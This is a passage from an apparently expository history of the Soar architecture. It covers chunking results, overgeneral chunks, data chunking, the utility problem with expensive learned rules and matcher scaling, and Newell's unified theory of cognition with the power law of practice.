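| Board stored as an array of tile numbers | 112 |
| Board stored as relations between tiles and cells, with an incremental goal test | 61 |

In an array, each position holds the number of the tile in that cell. To find which tiles are next to the gap, Soar has to read their numbers and absolute positions, and whatever it reads becomes part of the chunk's conditions. The relational representation stores separately which cells are neighbors and how each tile's position relates to where it belongs, so a chunk still applies if the pattern of tiles is rotated, reflected or moved to another part of the board. For example, the chunks Soar learned for putting tile 3 in place also solved a problem with tile 5, because the gap follows the same path, rotated. The chunks also worked for other goal boards,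 which Korf's original program could not handle.

Steier and colleagues add that, with suitably chosen problems, Soar could learn the entire table in three trials. They put the number of rules without sharing at 230 instead of 170, but give the same final figure of 61. We can't credit the representation with the whole fall from 112 to 61, because Laird and colleagues changed the goal test at the same time. But chunking was the same in both versions, and people made the changes that nearly halved the number of rules.

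### R1-Soar

R1, the Digital Equipment Corporation's program on which R1-Soar was modeled, had about 3,300 rules in 1984 and a database of more than 7,000 components. The first version of R1-Soar did about 16 percent of its job, and an extended version did about 25 percent. Laird and colleagues repeated their earlier runs on one small order, this time with chunking:

| Hand-written control rules | Decisions without learning | Decisions while learning | Decisions on a rerun | Chunks learned |
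|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1,731 | 485 | 7 | 59 |
| 2 | 243 | 111 | 7 | 14 |
| 10 | 150 | 90 | 7 | 12 |

The fall from 1,731 to 485 is impressive because it happened during a single order and nobody had adapted the learning mechanism to computer configuration. The order contained many similar subproblems, so Soar could reuse what it learned from the early ones. Still, the ten hand-written rules were more effective, even without any learning, because the 59 chunks Soar learned were more specific.

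The figure of seven decisions comes from running the same order again, when Soar had already stored the answers to its subproblems. It doesn't show whether learning from earlier orders helps with new ones, which would matter more to a company that configures computers.

Laird and colleagues studied this using the extended version and 15 typical orders. Soar processed the full set five times, with learning on only in the second and fourth passes, and kept its chunks from one order to the next. It built chunks only for the lowest subgoals in the stack. Chunks for higher subgoals cover more of the task, so they are less likely to be useful again unless the whole order is repeated.

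| Pass | Learning | Reduction in decisions compared with the first pass |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Off | – |
| 2 | On | 14% |
| 3 | Off | 49% |
| 4 | On | 49% |
| 5 | Off | 84% |

By the last pass, Soar was completing 11 of the 15 orders in nine decisions each, the minimum possible. It had also grown from 314 rules to 444. (All these figures count decisions, and a larger set of rules can make each decision slower.)

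The reductions of 49 and 84 percent came from orders that Soar had already worked on. Only the second pass involved orders it had not yet learned from, and the 14 percent reduction there came mostly from reuse within each order. There was little transfer between orders, and some of it was negative. A few overly general chunks about which operator to choose sent Soar down the wrong path, and it wasted time before recovering.

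Transfer was poor partly because many of the original rules tested for a particular number when they could have tested whether one quantity was larger than another. The chunks contained the same numbers, so they didn't apply to orders with different numbers. The extended version also began with 27 control rules, which left less search for chunking to remove. Laird and colleagues themselves advised caution about the details of this test.

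Steier and colleagues report similar results for Cypress-Soar, a program that designs sorting algorithms. It needed 90 to 97 percent fewer decisions to design the same algorithm again, but only 10 to 20 percent fewer to design a different one. Some learning transferred between algorithms because they all needed a small component to deal with lists of zero or one item, and after designing it once, Soar had a chunk for it.

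Ignoring some details during the search can produce broader chunks. In R1-Soar, look-ahead with two such simplifications saved 75 percent of the decisions, compared with 60 percent for learning alone. Combining the simplifications with learning saved 77 percent. Someone had to choose which details to leave out, and Steier and colleagues were still investigating how Soar might do this automatically.

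### Chunks that are too general

A chunk is correct only if its conditions include everything the result depended on. They usually do when the result depended on facts that rules matched, but they may not when it depended on something being absent.

Steier and colleagues give the example of finding the highest number in a set. Soar compares the numbers one at a time, keeping the highest so far, until none are left. Suppose the set is 3, 5 and 7. The record of rule firings shows that 7 is greater than 3 and 5, but not that these were the only numbers. The chunk could therefore give 7 as the highest number in any set that contains 3, 5 and 7, even if the set also contains 9.

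Soar uses an impasse to detect that nothing is left to compare. To build a correct chunk, it would have to find every reason why no further rule could fire and include them all in the chunk's conditions. Steier and colleagues say that this may be possible in principle but would take far too much computation, and that using the resulting chunk could be less efficient than solving the problem again. They therefore left these conditions out and accepted that some chunks would be wrong.

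Correcting an overgeneral chunk is awkward because Soar can't read or edit its own rules. In 1987, Soar could not yet recover from such chunks. By 1989, when a chunk led to an error, it could respond by trying something other than what it had learned to do. This limits the damage, but only once the error is apparent.

### Can chunking teach Soar anything new?

Everything Soar learned in these experiments already followed from its rules. Given enough time, it could have worked out each chunk's conclusion by search, as it did the first time. This suggests an objection to the claim that chunking is sufficient for all learning, namely that chunking only helps Soar reach the same conclusions faster.

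The distinction behind the objection comes from Dietterich's *Learning at the Knowledge Level* (1986). Newell had proposed describing a system at the *knowledge level*, by its goals and knowledge alone, assuming that it acts on everything that follows from what it knows. Dietterich applied this idea to learning programs, including LEX, which practiced solving integrals and learned when to use each technique. LEX had all the techniques from the start, so it could in principle already solve every integral it would ever solve. Practice made it faster without adding to its knowledge, which Dietterich called *symbol-level learning*.

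Dietterich contrasted this with two kinds of *knowledge-level learning*. A database program that knows that all men are mortal, and is then told that Homer is a man, gains a fact it could not have deduced. A program that infers a general rule from several examples goes further, because the rule doesn't follow logically even from the examples. Dietterich didn't say which kind of learning Soar did, but Soar's chunks in the eight puzzle and R1-Soar closely resemble what LEX learned.

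Symbol-level learning can be very valuable, which weakens the objection. Dietterich pointed out that on this definition a chess grandmaster's years of study add no knowledge, since the rules of chess already determine the best move in every position. He found this conclusion very unsatisfying. But a general intelligence must also be able to learn facts it can't deduce, such as a stranger's name. Even when a person advised Soar on algebra problems, Soar first checked that the advice was correct and built its chunks from that check, so those chunks also followed from what it already knew.

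### Data chunking

The Soar group replied by showing that chunking could store new facts. Rosenbloom and colleagues explain how with an experiment in which Soar sees the nonsense word "gaf" and must remember it. Learning to *recognize* the word is fairly easy. Soar examines "gaf" in a subgoal and returns the fact that it has occurred. The resulting chunk has "gaf" in its conditions, so it fires whenever the word appears again.

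To *recall* the word, Soar needs a chunk with "gaf" in its actions and not in its conditions, because the word won't be there when Soar has to produce it. The obvious approach is to copy the word in a subgoal and return the copy. But the copy depends on the original, so the trace puts "gaf" into the conditions. The resulting chunk produces "gaf" only when "gaf" is already present, which is useless. Rosenbloom and colleagues call this the *data chunking problem*, and they solve it in the following way:

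1. Soar learns to recognize "gaf", as above.
2. In a new subgoal, it starts to build words from letters that it can already retrieve. The researchers had supplied all 26.
3. It uses the word it has seen only to rank the letters, so that it tries "g", then "a", then "f". Because chunking doesn't trace back through rankings, this adds no conditions.
4. It can't compare the finished word with the original, since that would bring the original into the conditions. Instead, it checks whether the word is one that it recognizes but can't yet recall.
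5. The word "gaf" passes this test, so Soar returns it as the result, and the new chunk can produce "gaf" without the word being present.

This doesn't cheat the tracing procedure, even though the chunk exists only because Soar saw the word. The rankings only save time. Without them, Soar could still go through the 26³ = 17,576 three-letter strings until it found one it recognized. The new information comes from the recognition chunk, which Soar could not have built without seeing "gaf".

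The method creates another problem because a recall chunk with no conditions fires all the time, and thousands of them would fill Soar's working memory with irrelevant facts. Rosenbloom and colleagues therefore had Soar learn cues for when to retrieve each fact. For example, Soar might have stored a fact about a cat called Fred and then be given one about a dog called Fido. It retrieves Fred, finds that the third letters of the names differ, and learns to reject Fred in favor of Fido when the third letter is "d". Many such rules together form a branching series of tests that leads to the right object.

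### How far the reply succeeds

Data chunking answers the strongest form of the objection. Nothing in Soar's existing knowledge implied that "gaf" was on the list, so learning this was knowledge-level learning by Dietterich's definition. Soar learned it through chunking, the only mechanism that wrote to its long-term memory.

Rosenbloom and Aasman (1990), in *Knowledge Level and Inductive Uses of Chunking (EBL)*, extended the reply to learning general concepts from examples. In their account, a system can start out able to construct every possible piece of knowledge while believing none of it, and experience then determines which pieces it comes to believe. They had Soar learn that an object is "good" if it is mobile, whatever its shape or size. The first good example was a large wheeled square. Soar listed every description that fitted it at any level of generality, such as "wheeled", "mobile"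 and "any" for its mobility. A second good example, a large tracked ellipse, eliminated "wheeled" and all the descriptions specific to squares. A bad example, a large stationary rectangle, eliminated "any" for mobility, which left "mobile".

Rosenbloom and Aasman present this as a compelling case of learning that goes beyond deduction, but that is debatable by Dietterich's standards. He notes that when a program chooses from a finite number of possible concepts, ruling them out one by one can be described as deduction from the assumption that one of them is correct. Soar's descriptions in this experiment came from a small fixed set of categories. This was still knowledge-level learning, because the examples came from outside, but it is weak evidence that Soar could make inductive leaps.

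It is also doubtful how much of the learning was due to chunking. Rosenbloom and Aasman acknowledge that chunking stored the results of the generalization but didn't make them any more general. Categories and elimination rules that they had supplied did the generalizing. Because Soar couldn't read its own rules, it couldn't use the chunks from its ordinary problem solving to refine a concept. They had to write a second system, running on top of the first, to interpret rules and build explanations.

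Rosenbloom and colleagues concluded from the memory experiments that Soar was good at supporting knowledge of how to do things, but that there were "still significant questions" about its knowledge of facts and past events. Soar's problem solving had to go through "a number of contortions" to produce the right chunks, and they would probably have designed a memory for events differently if they had been free to start again.

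They still resisted adding a separate mechanism for storing facts, because a new component can interfere with the existing ones, and the number of possible interactions grows very quickly. They also thought they had learned something from working within the limits of chunking, which had forced Soar to remember things by reconstructing them from familiar parts, as some psychologists believed people do. These are good reasons to explore a single mechanism thoroughly before giving it up, but they are not evidence that one mechanism is enough. Soar's later development suggests that it wasn't. The version Laird described in 2022 still has chunking, but it also has separate memories for facts and past events, and another mechanism for learning from rewards.

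## Why could learning make these systems slower?

Chunking greatly reduced the number of decisions Soar needed, but that number leaves out how long each decision takes. Soar has to compare its rules with working memory throughout every elaboration phase, and each new chunk can add to this work whether or not it ever fires. If the extra matching takes more time than the chunks save, learning makes Soar slower. This is the *utility problem*, and it also affected other programs that learned rules from their own problem solving. For a single rule, the sum is:

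> net saving = (time saved per use × number of uses) − (matching cost per step × number of steps)

A rule saves time only when it fires, but the system spends time matching it at every step. If a rule saves 100 milliseconds per use and takes one millisecond to match, it has to fire more than once in every hundred steps to save time overall. A correct rule that is occasionally useful can therefore still slow the system down.

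### How PRODIGY decided which rules to keep

Steven Minton built this calculation into PRODIGY, a planning program that learned rules for guiding its own search. As Minton, Carbonell and colleagues wrote in *Acquiring Effective Search Control Rules* (1987), the total benefit of such knowledge must outweigh the total time spent testing whether it applies. PRODIGY used *explanation-based learning*, which works out why a choice succeeded or failed and turns the explanation into a general rule. Chunking is a form of this method. Researchers had usually accepted a learned rule if its conditions used terms that were simple to test. In a 1988 book, Minton argued that this did not guarantee a faster program, because it ignored the time taken to use the rule. He proposed measuring that time, as Zito-Wolf (1991) explains in *Book Review*.

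PRODIGY first simplified each new rule to make it faster to match, then tried it out. According to *COMPOSER* (Gratch and DeJong, 1992), PRODIGY used a single example to estimate how much time a rule saved and credited the rule with that amount every time it applied, but measured the matching time directly. It dropped a rule when the total matching time exceeded the total savings.

Zito-Wolf reports that typically only about 20 percent of the rules were kept. With these, PRODIGY solved problems two to three times faster in three test domains (stacking blocks, moving a robot between rooms, and scheduling jobs in a workshop), which was close to what hand-written rules achieved. Simplifying rules and discarding rules were both critical to the result. Zito-Wolf was less sure about larger problems. Rules that remove options at every choice should help more as problems grow, because the number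 of paths grows exponentially, but Minton's data did not clearly show this.

PRODIGY's estimates could also be badly wrong, because a single example might be unusual and PRODIGY ignored how its rules affected one another. If two rules steered it away from the same dead end, for instance, each might receive full credit. Gratch and DeJong note that PRODIGY could end up with rules that made it up to ten times slower than having no rules at all.

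Gratch and DeJong's program, COMPOSER, recorded what each candidate rule would have done, without letting it affect the search, and calculated from the record how much time the rule would have saved. It adopted a rule only when it had strong statistical evidence of a net gain. It then started measuring the other candidates again from scratch, because a rule's value depends on which rules are already in use. COMPOSER outperformed PRODIGY's method and three others in all three domains they tried, in one case by adopting no rules.

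Etzioni (1990), in *Why PRODIGY/EBL Works*, proposed a way to predict which rules would help. He argued that PRODIGY's success depended on finding nonrecursive explanations, in which no step relies on another step of the same kind. His program STATIC, which analyzed the definition of a domain without practicing on problems, matched PRODIGY's performance in all of Minton's problem spaces. But nonrecursive rules could also do harm. In the domain where COMPOSER adopted no rules, both STATIC's and PRODIGY's ways of choosing rules had made performance worse.

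### A search inside the matcher

In Soar, a handful of chunks could cause a severe slowdown because of how Soar matches its rules. It uses an algorithm called Rete, which Kim and Rosenbloom explain in *Bounding the Cost of Learned Rules*. Rete compiles the conditions of all the rules into a network. One part of the network tests facts individually, such as finding all the facts about which points on a map are neighbors. The other part joins facts that fit together, such as "A is next to B" and "B is next to C". Each join stores its partial matches, called *tokens*. Rete saves work by keeping tokens from one cycle to the next and by letting rules that begin with the same conditions share part of the network. The time per token is roughly constant, so the number of tokens is a standard measure of matching effort.

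Tambe, Newell and Rosenbloom (1990), in *The Problem of Expensive Chunks and its Solution by Restricting Expressiveness*, show how this effort can explode. Their example is a large grid on which every point has four neighbors. Soar has to get from one point to another that is four moves away. With good guidance, it considers four options at each of the four steps, which takes 16 tokens in a simplified model. The resulting chunk is roughly:

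> If Soar is at point x and wants to reach point d, and x is connected to y, y to z, z to w, and w to d, then prefer moving to y.

The chunk is very general, because it works for any two points that four moves can connect. But the matcher has to find every way of satisfying the chunk's conditions. Each partial path has four continuations, so the four conditions about connections generate 4 + 16 + 64 + 256 = 340 tokens in a single step. Most of this effort is wasted, since the 256 complete paths lead to only 25 different points.

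If every point has *b* connections, a rule with conditions for a path of length *k* can build *bᵏ* partial matches at its last condition. With four connections and a path of length six, that is 4⁶ = 4,096. Kim and Rosenbloom recorded almost exactly this growth in a learned rule for a finite grid, where successive conditions had 4, 16, 64, 255, 1,011 and 3,989 partial matches.

Chunking had removed a search from the problem space, but a larger one appeared inside the matcher. Soar can use search control to ignore unpromising moves in the problem space, but the matcher runs to completion, and Soar's knowledge cannot be used to guide or stop it.

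### How often chunks were expensive

Tambe and colleagues counted the actions that Soar's rules carried out in eight tasks, before and after chunking, and measured the matching time per action. The overall speedup in matching is the factor by which the number of actions fell, divided by the factor by which the time per action rose. A figure below 1 means that Soar became slower.

| Task | Reduction in actions | Increase in time per action | Overall speedup | Chunks |
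|---|---|---|---|---|
| Magic-square | 6.59 times | about 25 times | 0.25 | 5 |
| 2-Queens | 5.21 times | about 17 times | 0.32 | 3 |
| Grid | 13.54 times | about 17 times | 0.85 | 14 |
| Eight puzzle | 6.53 times | about 7 times | 0.99 | 11 |
| Farmer | 11.09 times | about 2.2 times | 5.04 | 14 |
| Monkey and bananas | 6.20 times | about 1.2 times | 5.16 | 4 |
| Water jug | 9.13 times | about 1.8 times | 5.22 | 11 |
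| Syllogisms | 11.59 times | about 1.1 times | 10.27 | 10 |

The magic-square task is to arrange numbers in a three-by-three square so that every row, column and diagonal has the same sum. After learning just five chunks, Soar needed 6.59 times fewer actions but spent four times as long on matching. On syllogisms, chunking reduced the number of actions by a factor of nearly twelve and made matching about ten times faster.

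The four tasks with expensive chunks were the only ones Tambe and colleagues found among several dozen in the Soar project's history, although three more cases turned up after they had finished. The problem was therefore uncommon, but the measurements understate how bad it could get, because they had shrunk these four tasks, whose full versions Soar could not have handled after learning. For example, they cut the usual queens puzzle from eight queens on a chessboard to two queens on a three-by-three board.

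The number of conditions in a chunk explained little of this, since slow chunks averaged 23 and fast ones 18. It mattered more whether conditions could match many facts at once, as "connected to" can on the grid. With the conditions in the best possible order, the four tasks with slow chunks ran two to three times faster per action, but finding that order could take an hour for a single rule.

Tambe and colleagues also point out that matching such rules is NP-hard, because a rule and a working memory can encode the problem of finding one network inside another. A method that matched every rule quickly could therefore be used to solve a large class of difficult problems quickly. This doesn't prove that matching has to take exponential time. The growth on the grid occurs because Rete builds every partial match.

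### Restricting what rules can express

PRODIGY's solution didn't suit Soar, which can't inspect its own rules and so can't reason about how much computation each one takes. Tambe and colleagues also decided against building a test for this, or a time limit, into the architecture. A time limit might cut off a rule that was controlling an important device at a critical moment. They wanted a guarantee that chunking would never produce a rule that took too much computation.

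They did this by restricting how programmers could represent a task. In the original grid, each point has an attribute called "connected" with four values, one for each neighbor, and the matcher has to try all four. Under the restriction, every attribute can have only one value, so a point has four separate attributes for the neighbors above, below, left and right. The chunk for the same four-move trip then specifies a route, such as up, right, up, right. Matching it takes four tokens instead of 340. The work needed to match any chunk grows only in proportion to its number of conditions.

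This chunk is less general because it works only for trips with that exact route. Soar needs 25 such chunks to reach all the points that the original chunk covered. Matching all 25 takes 100 tokens, still much less than 340, because Soar learns only one route to each point instead of finding every route as the original chunk did. This saving disappears if the map is a branching tree with a single path to each endpoint, since there are no redundant routes to leave out. Covering every endpoint then takes an exponential number of restricted chunks, and matching them all takes as much work as matching the general one. Even then, the work increases gradually as Soar encounters new cases, and many cases may never come up.

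In practice, the restricted representation saved time. With the original representation of the eight puzzle, a run took 28.7 seconds before learning and 34.6 seconds afterward. With the restricted one, the time fell from 26.7 to 8.9 seconds, although Soar needed 86 chunks instead of 11 to cover the same situations. Tambe and colleagues chose the extra practice problems by hand, so these timings leave out the time an ordinary learner would spend gaining the same experience. They therefore also ran both versions on 20 random eight-puzzle problems, with learning on throughout. The restricted version needed more decisions but took less time on every problem.

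The restriction also made more work for programmers. A rule could no longer refer to any member of an unordered set, so they had to arrange sets as lists or other structures and write operators to go through them. Converting the roughly 450 rules of R1-Soar took one person two days, less than the week or two that Tambe and colleagues expected. But R1-Soar was an easy case, because it used only four such sets and had no expensive chunks.

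### Keeping search control in learned rules

Kim and Rosenbloom looked for a solution that let programmers represent tasks as they liked. They called a learned rule expensive if using it took more computation than the problem solving it replaced, and they traced the extra computation to information that the learning procedure threw away. They analyzed a more standard version of explanation-based learning instead of chunking so that their results would apply more widely.

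The most important loss was search control. Like the later form of chunking, this procedure left out preferences that only rank the options. Those preferences had kept Soar on a single path across the grid, and without them the learned rule matched every path. Kim and Rosenbloom therefore made the preferences part of the rule, so that the matcher would make the same choices Soar had made. They also merged partial matches that led to the same result, and kept the conditions grouped as Soar had originally used them instead of flattening them into one list. After these changes, no condition in the grid rule had more than four tokens, where one had previously reached 3,989.

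With all three changes, they proved that using a rule in the situation where Soar learned it never generates more tokens than the original problem solving. They also timed the results on tasks known to produce expensive rules:

| Task | Ordinary learned rules, compared with no learning | Rules with all three changes, compared with no learning |
|---|---|---|
| Grid, paths of length six | 8 times slower | More than twice as fast |
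| Grid, paths of length seven | About 80 times slower | More than twice as fast |
| Three queens | More than 10 times slower | 3 to 4 times faster |
| Four queens | Ran out of memory | 3 to 4 times faster |
| Magic-square | Could not finish learning | Twice as fast |

When the path became one move longer, the slowdown grew from a factor of 8 to a factor of 80. In a system that learns without supervision, a slowdown like this could become disastrous with little warning.

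This remedy also makes rules more specific, though less so than restricting the representation does, and it requires a substantially different matcher. The proof covers only the situation in which Soar learned the rule, so in a new situation the rule might apply and displace a faster way of solving the problem. Keeping the preferences also seems to conflict with data chunking, Soar's way of memorizing facts, which works only because chunking leaves those preferences out.

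### Can a system match 100,000 rules?

Even if every rule is quick to match, a large enough number of them could overwhelm the matcher. Tambe and colleagues call this the *average growth effect*. In their restricted version of the grid, 142 chunks, each quick to match, roughly doubled the time per action. They hoped that parallel computers would handle the extra work.

Doorenbos, Tambe and Newell tested the effect on a much larger scale with Dispatcher-Soar, a program that worked out how to get messages to the right people in an organization. It started with 1,819 rules and, while solving 200 randomly generated problems, learned 10,112 more, about one for every six decisions. Some of the new rules stored answers from an outside database, and Dispatcher-Soar solved 42 of the problems without consulting the database. On a separate set of test problems, the number of decisions fell sharply at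 first and then more slowly, so the later rules still helped, but less than the early ones.

Doorenbos and colleagues were surprised that the number of tokens per decision did not rise. They could not explain this, because the network had grown eightfold and the chunks contained plenty of variables and often matched. The time per decision did rise, starting at 1.28 seconds and increasing by about 0.47 seconds for every 10,000 chunks, and they couldn't explain that either.

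A year later, *Matching 100,000 Learned Rules* (Doorenbos, 1993) reported on several larger systems, including one that had learned 113,938 rules, the most of any AI system up to then. Doorenbos found that Rete did not scale well in these systems, partly because each change to working memory affected more rules as the total grew. This may also explain the slower decisions in Dispatcher-Soar. When a new fact reaches a join and finds no match, the check takes time but produces no token, so a count of tokens would miss it.

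Doorenbos added an optimization that avoids many of these checks. If one side of a join is empty, nothing that arrives on the other side can produce a match, so the matcher can disconnect the join until the empty side has an entry. The developed form of this algorithm is called Rete/UL, for "unlinking". With the 1993 version, two of the systems learned more than 100,000 rules without slowing down significantly. Kim and Rosenbloom cite further work by Doorenbos in which a system learned over a million rules, and the computation required grew more slowly than the number of rules.

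### What was still unsolved

By the mid-1990s, the number of rules was no longer a serious obstacle, at least in the systems that Doorenbos tested. Individual rules could still be slow to match, because unlinking does not help with a rule whose conditions have thousands of partial matches. Soar's users could avoid such rules by restricting the representation, but they then had to rewrite tasks, and the system had to learn many more chunks. Kim and Rosenbloom's method removed the need for that restriction, but they had not yet combined it with a matcher for very large rule sets. They note that without a guarantee from one of these two approaches, the alternative had been to turn this kind of learning off in systems that had to act in real time. This was a considerable concession, because chunking was Soar's only learning mechanism. Slow matching was only one of the difficulties that Soar faced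 as a route to general intelligence.

Some rules can still take a current version of Soar too long to match. In *CORGI*, Weitekamp (2025) tested Soar with a rule about a company whose remote employees send valentines to junior colleagues in other cities. The rule had to find a sender, the sender's project, a Houston department, and between one and five different recipients in a working memory of just 50 objects. Soar took 3 milliseconds with one recipient, 800 milliseconds with two, and 665 seconds with three. With four, Weitekamp stopped the run after ten hours.

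He designed this rule to be difficult for Rete, but reports that his own teachable agents regularly learn rules with patterns that are hard to match. The agents generalize from examples, and when they mistakenly treat two unrelated rules as instances of one, the resulting rule can have very few constraints. A programmer writing such a rule by hand would notice the problem and divide the rule into smaller steps.

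Weitekamp's matcher, CORGI, found a match in 2 milliseconds or less for any number of recipients. It records which pairs of objects are compatible, such as a sender and a possible recipient, but doesn't store larger combinations. It then works backward through these records to build complete matches one at a time, as the program needs them. The records grow at most with the square of the number of objects in working memory.

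Finding out whether a rule has any match can be NP-hard, so Weitekamp's claim that finding a single match also takes at most quadratic time can't be true for every rule unless P = NP. Suppose a rule has three variables that must be matched to different objects, and only two objects are available. Any two of the variables can be given different objects, so the records of pairs show no conflict, but there is no complete match. CORGI can discover this only by trying combinations, and rules with more variables can have far more combinations.

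The comparison also covers only one match cycle. CORGI stopped after finding one match, while Soar looked for all of them. Soar often needs them all because its rules fire in parallel for every match. In the eight puzzle, for example, the rule that proposes moves has to match once for each tile that can slide into the gap.

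## How did Newell divide thinking between search and memory, and did people fit the theory?

Chunks that were slow to match slowed Soar down, but they also mattered for psychology, because by the late 1980s Newell was treating Soar as a theory of human thought, and people often have to act within a second. He presented the theory in the William James Lectures at Harvard in 1987 and then in his book *Unified Theories of Cognition* (1990).

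Newell argued that psychologists had found many reliable regularities but explained them with small theories that each covered only a few. He wanted theories that covered perception, thought and action together, and he made his case by offering Soar as an example, hoping that others would build rivals. Newell (1992), in *Précis of Unified theories of cognition*, lists what the book uses Soar to explain, including reaction times, typing, memory, practice, puzzles, syllogisms, language and child development, though he admitted that the depth varied. *In Pursuit of Mind* calls Soar "in many ways a weak vessel" for the attempt, because it had little ability to interact with an environment and most of the psychological models were still in development.

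### Two kinds of search

Newell based his account of thinking on a distinction between two kinds of search. In *problem-space search*, a solver deliberately applies operators to states to see where they lead. In *knowledge search*, the solver retrieves what it already knows about the current step. Soar does this by matching rules before every decision, so knowledge search takes place inside problem-space search.

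A system can arrange its memory in advance for quick access, but it can't do this with a problem space, because most of the states don't exist until an operator produces them. Newell, Rosenbloom and Laird (1989), in *Symbolic architectures for cognition*, argue for a memory in which the facts of the current task directly retrieve stored knowledge, as when a rule's conditions match working memory. Such a system can reach anything it knows in roughly constant time, without working out where to look. Expensive chunks threaten this idea, because the time to match them is far from constant.

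### Preparation and deliberation

Newell used *preparation* to mean stored knowledge and *deliberation* to mean search at the time of acting. A system can often reach the same level of performance with more of one and less of the other.

To illustrate the trade-off with invented numbers, suppose there are 100 kinds of problem, and each requires eight choices with three options each. One rule settles one choice in one kind of problem, and trying a complete sequence of choices takes a tenth of a second.

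| Stored rules | Choices left to search | Most sequences to try | Longest time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 8 | 6,561 | 11 minutes |
| 400 | 4 | 81 | 8 seconds |
| 700 | 1 | 3 | 0.3 seconds |
| 800 | 0 | 1 | 0.1 seconds |

All four systems solve every problem, so they perform equally well if time doesn't matter. The first 400 rules save nearly eleven minutes, and the other 400 save only eight seconds. But a system that must act within a second also needs 200 of the other 400, which leaves it at most nine sequences to try. Each rule has to be written or learned, but it can then be used any number of times, whereas the search has to be done again for every problem.

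Newell drew this trade-off as a chart. The vertical axis shows how much knowledge a system has immediately available, measured in rules or their equivalent, and the horizontal axis shows how many situations it examines per task. Both scales are logarithmic. Curves of equal performance slope downward. A system can trade knowledge for search along a curve and perform equally well, but it has to move to a higher curve to perform better.

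Newell put chess machines far to the right and fairly low. His example was Hitech, built at Carnegie Mellon, which examined millions of positions per move using a modest amount of chess knowledge. He put expert systems such as R1 on the left, because they had hundreds or thousands of rules and did very little search. He placed people higher than both. A chess master knows tens of thousands of familiar patterns and considers perhaps a hundred positions before moving.

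Other evidence from chess supports this placement. World-class players don't examine many more moves than weaker experts, but they notice the promising ones much earlier. A top grandmaster playing half a dozen other grandmasters at once has little time to look ahead, yet plays only slightly below tournament strength. This suggests that recognizing patterns accounts for much of a master's skill, although even in these games the player can look ahead a little.

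The chart is only a rough guide, because there is no common unit of knowledge. Newell and his coauthors found it hard to compare units of memory across architectures. They judged a single production to be about a hundred times larger than a word of computer memory and about a hundred times smaller than a frame, a data structure that many AI programs used. A system's height on the chart could therefore change a great deal with the choice of unit. Hitech shows a further difficulty. According to *In Pursuit of Mind*, its design grew out of Newell's observation that only 4,000 to 5,000 different legal moves can ever arise in chess. The designers stored all of them in hardware, which tested which ones applied at each position. These stored moves are also a form of preparation, but they are not what people mean by a chess master's knowledge.

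### How much search fits into a second?

To decide where people must be on the chart, Newell looked at how fast the brain works. He arranged human action by the time it takes, with each level roughly ten times slower than the one below:

| Approximate time | What happens | Newell's name for the range |
|---|---|---|
| 1 millisecond | A neuron acts | Biological band |
| 10 milliseconds | A small neural circuit acts | Biological band |
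| 100 milliseconds | A person makes one elementary choice | Cognitive band |
| 1 second | A person carries out a simple operation | Cognitive band |
| 10 seconds | A person completes a small task | Cognitive band |
| Minutes to hours | A person works through a larger task | Rational band |
| Days to months | People act in groups and organizations | Social band |

Recognizably cognitive behavior takes about one second to produce. Neural circuits take about 10 milliseconds per step, so in that second the brain has time for only about a hundred steps in sequence, however much it does in parallel. Newell called this the real-time constraint on cognition.

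Soar's parts fit this scale. Lewis, Huffman and colleagues assume in *Soar as a Unified Theory of Cognition* (1990) that one access to long-term memory takes on the order of 10 milliseconds. A decision usually needs several successive accesses, so it takes on the order of 100 milliseconds, and Soar makes about ten decisions per second. At this rate, the 21 decisions that Soar used to compare three moves in the eight puzzle would take a person about two seconds. If a stored rule picked the move, one decision would be enough.

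Reading leaves even less time. At 200 to 300 words per minute, a reader has 200 to 300 milliseconds for each word, enough for two or three decisions. NL-Soar, a model of language comprehension, therefore applied one "comprehend" operator to each word. If rules could carry out the operator directly, the model went on to the next word. Otherwise it reached an impasse and used other problem spaces to work out the word's role, checking grammar and meaning one constraint at a time. Chunking then combined these checks into a rule that performed them all at once.

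In a test on a very small set of sentences, about half of the model's chunks were tied to particular words, and most of the others to particular grammatical forms and categories of meaning. Transfer to new sentences was limited. Lewis and colleagues concluded that fluent comprehension on this theory depends on many fairly specific chunks, and that more research was needed to show whether this would be enough.

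The time scale also explains why behavior that looks like search may involve little mental search. Browser-Soar simulated 67 seconds of a programmer looking through on-line help for a graphics command. The programmer opened the wrong help text three times and changed strategy twice, but most of the simulated behavior was a routine skill, in which each step followed from a familiar goal. The simulation covered only one episode with one user.

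The timings are assumptions. Nobody had measured a production firing in the brain, and Newell meant each figure only as an order of magnitude. Even so, the timings rule out a theory that requires a person to try fifty alternatives one after another before reading the next word. They also rule out a version of Soar in which people regularly use rules with thousands of partial matches, unless the brain can match them in parallel.

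### The power law of practice

Practice turns deliberation into preparation, so a theory of this kind should predict how people speed up. On many tasks, the time falls quickly at first and then more and more slowly. A common description is the *power law of practice*:

> T = B × N^(−α)

Here *T* is the time for one trial, *N* is the number of trials so far, *B* is the time for the first trial, and *α* sets how steeply the time falls. If *α* is 0.3, ten times as much practice cuts the time roughly in half, so a person halves their time by about the tenth trial, again by about the hundredth, and again by about the thousandth. Plotted on two logarithmic axes, the times form a straight line.

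In 1982, Rosenbloom and Newell, in *Learning by Chunking*, noted that psychologists had known of such curves since 1926. They thought that a law covering so many tasks probably had a single cause. Their explanation had three main parts:

1. People learn chunks at a constant average rate, each one combining smaller patterns they already know.
2. A person can deal with one chunk faster than with its separate parts.
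3. Large patterns recur less often than small ones.

Early in practice, a person learns small patterns that turn up constantly, so each new chunk saves time on many trials. Later chunks cover larger patterns and save more time when they apply, but those patterns seldom occur. The person therefore keeps learning at the same rate but improves more slowly.

They tested this on a task devised by the psychologist Seibel. Ten lights sit above ten buttons, and on each trial some of the lights come on and the person has to press the matching buttons. There are 1,023 possible patterns (2¹⁰, minus the one in which every light is off). Any given setting of two particular lights occurs on about one trial in four, while a given setting of all ten occurs once in 1,023. Seibel's data covered 76,725 trials and followed a power law.

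Rosenbloom and Newell built their model in Xaps2, a production system that preceded Soar. Whenever the model processed two patterns in succession, it could combine them into a chunk. The model was so slow that it completed only nine trials, using five lights and one hand. They therefore wrote a faster simulation that kept track of the chunks and estimated the time for each trial as 13 cycles plus 31 for every pattern used. A trial would take 168 cycles with five patterns and 44 with a single large chunk. Over 72,633 simulated trials, the times followed a power law too.

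This was a success for the chunking theory, since the researchers didn't put the curve into the program. But they had to slow the learning down by giving the model a one percent chance of forming a chunk at each opportunity. Otherwise it would have mastered all the combinations in three to four passes, or about 3,400 trials, while people were still improving after tens of thousands. The simulation is therefore evidence about the shape of the curve, but not about how fast people learn.

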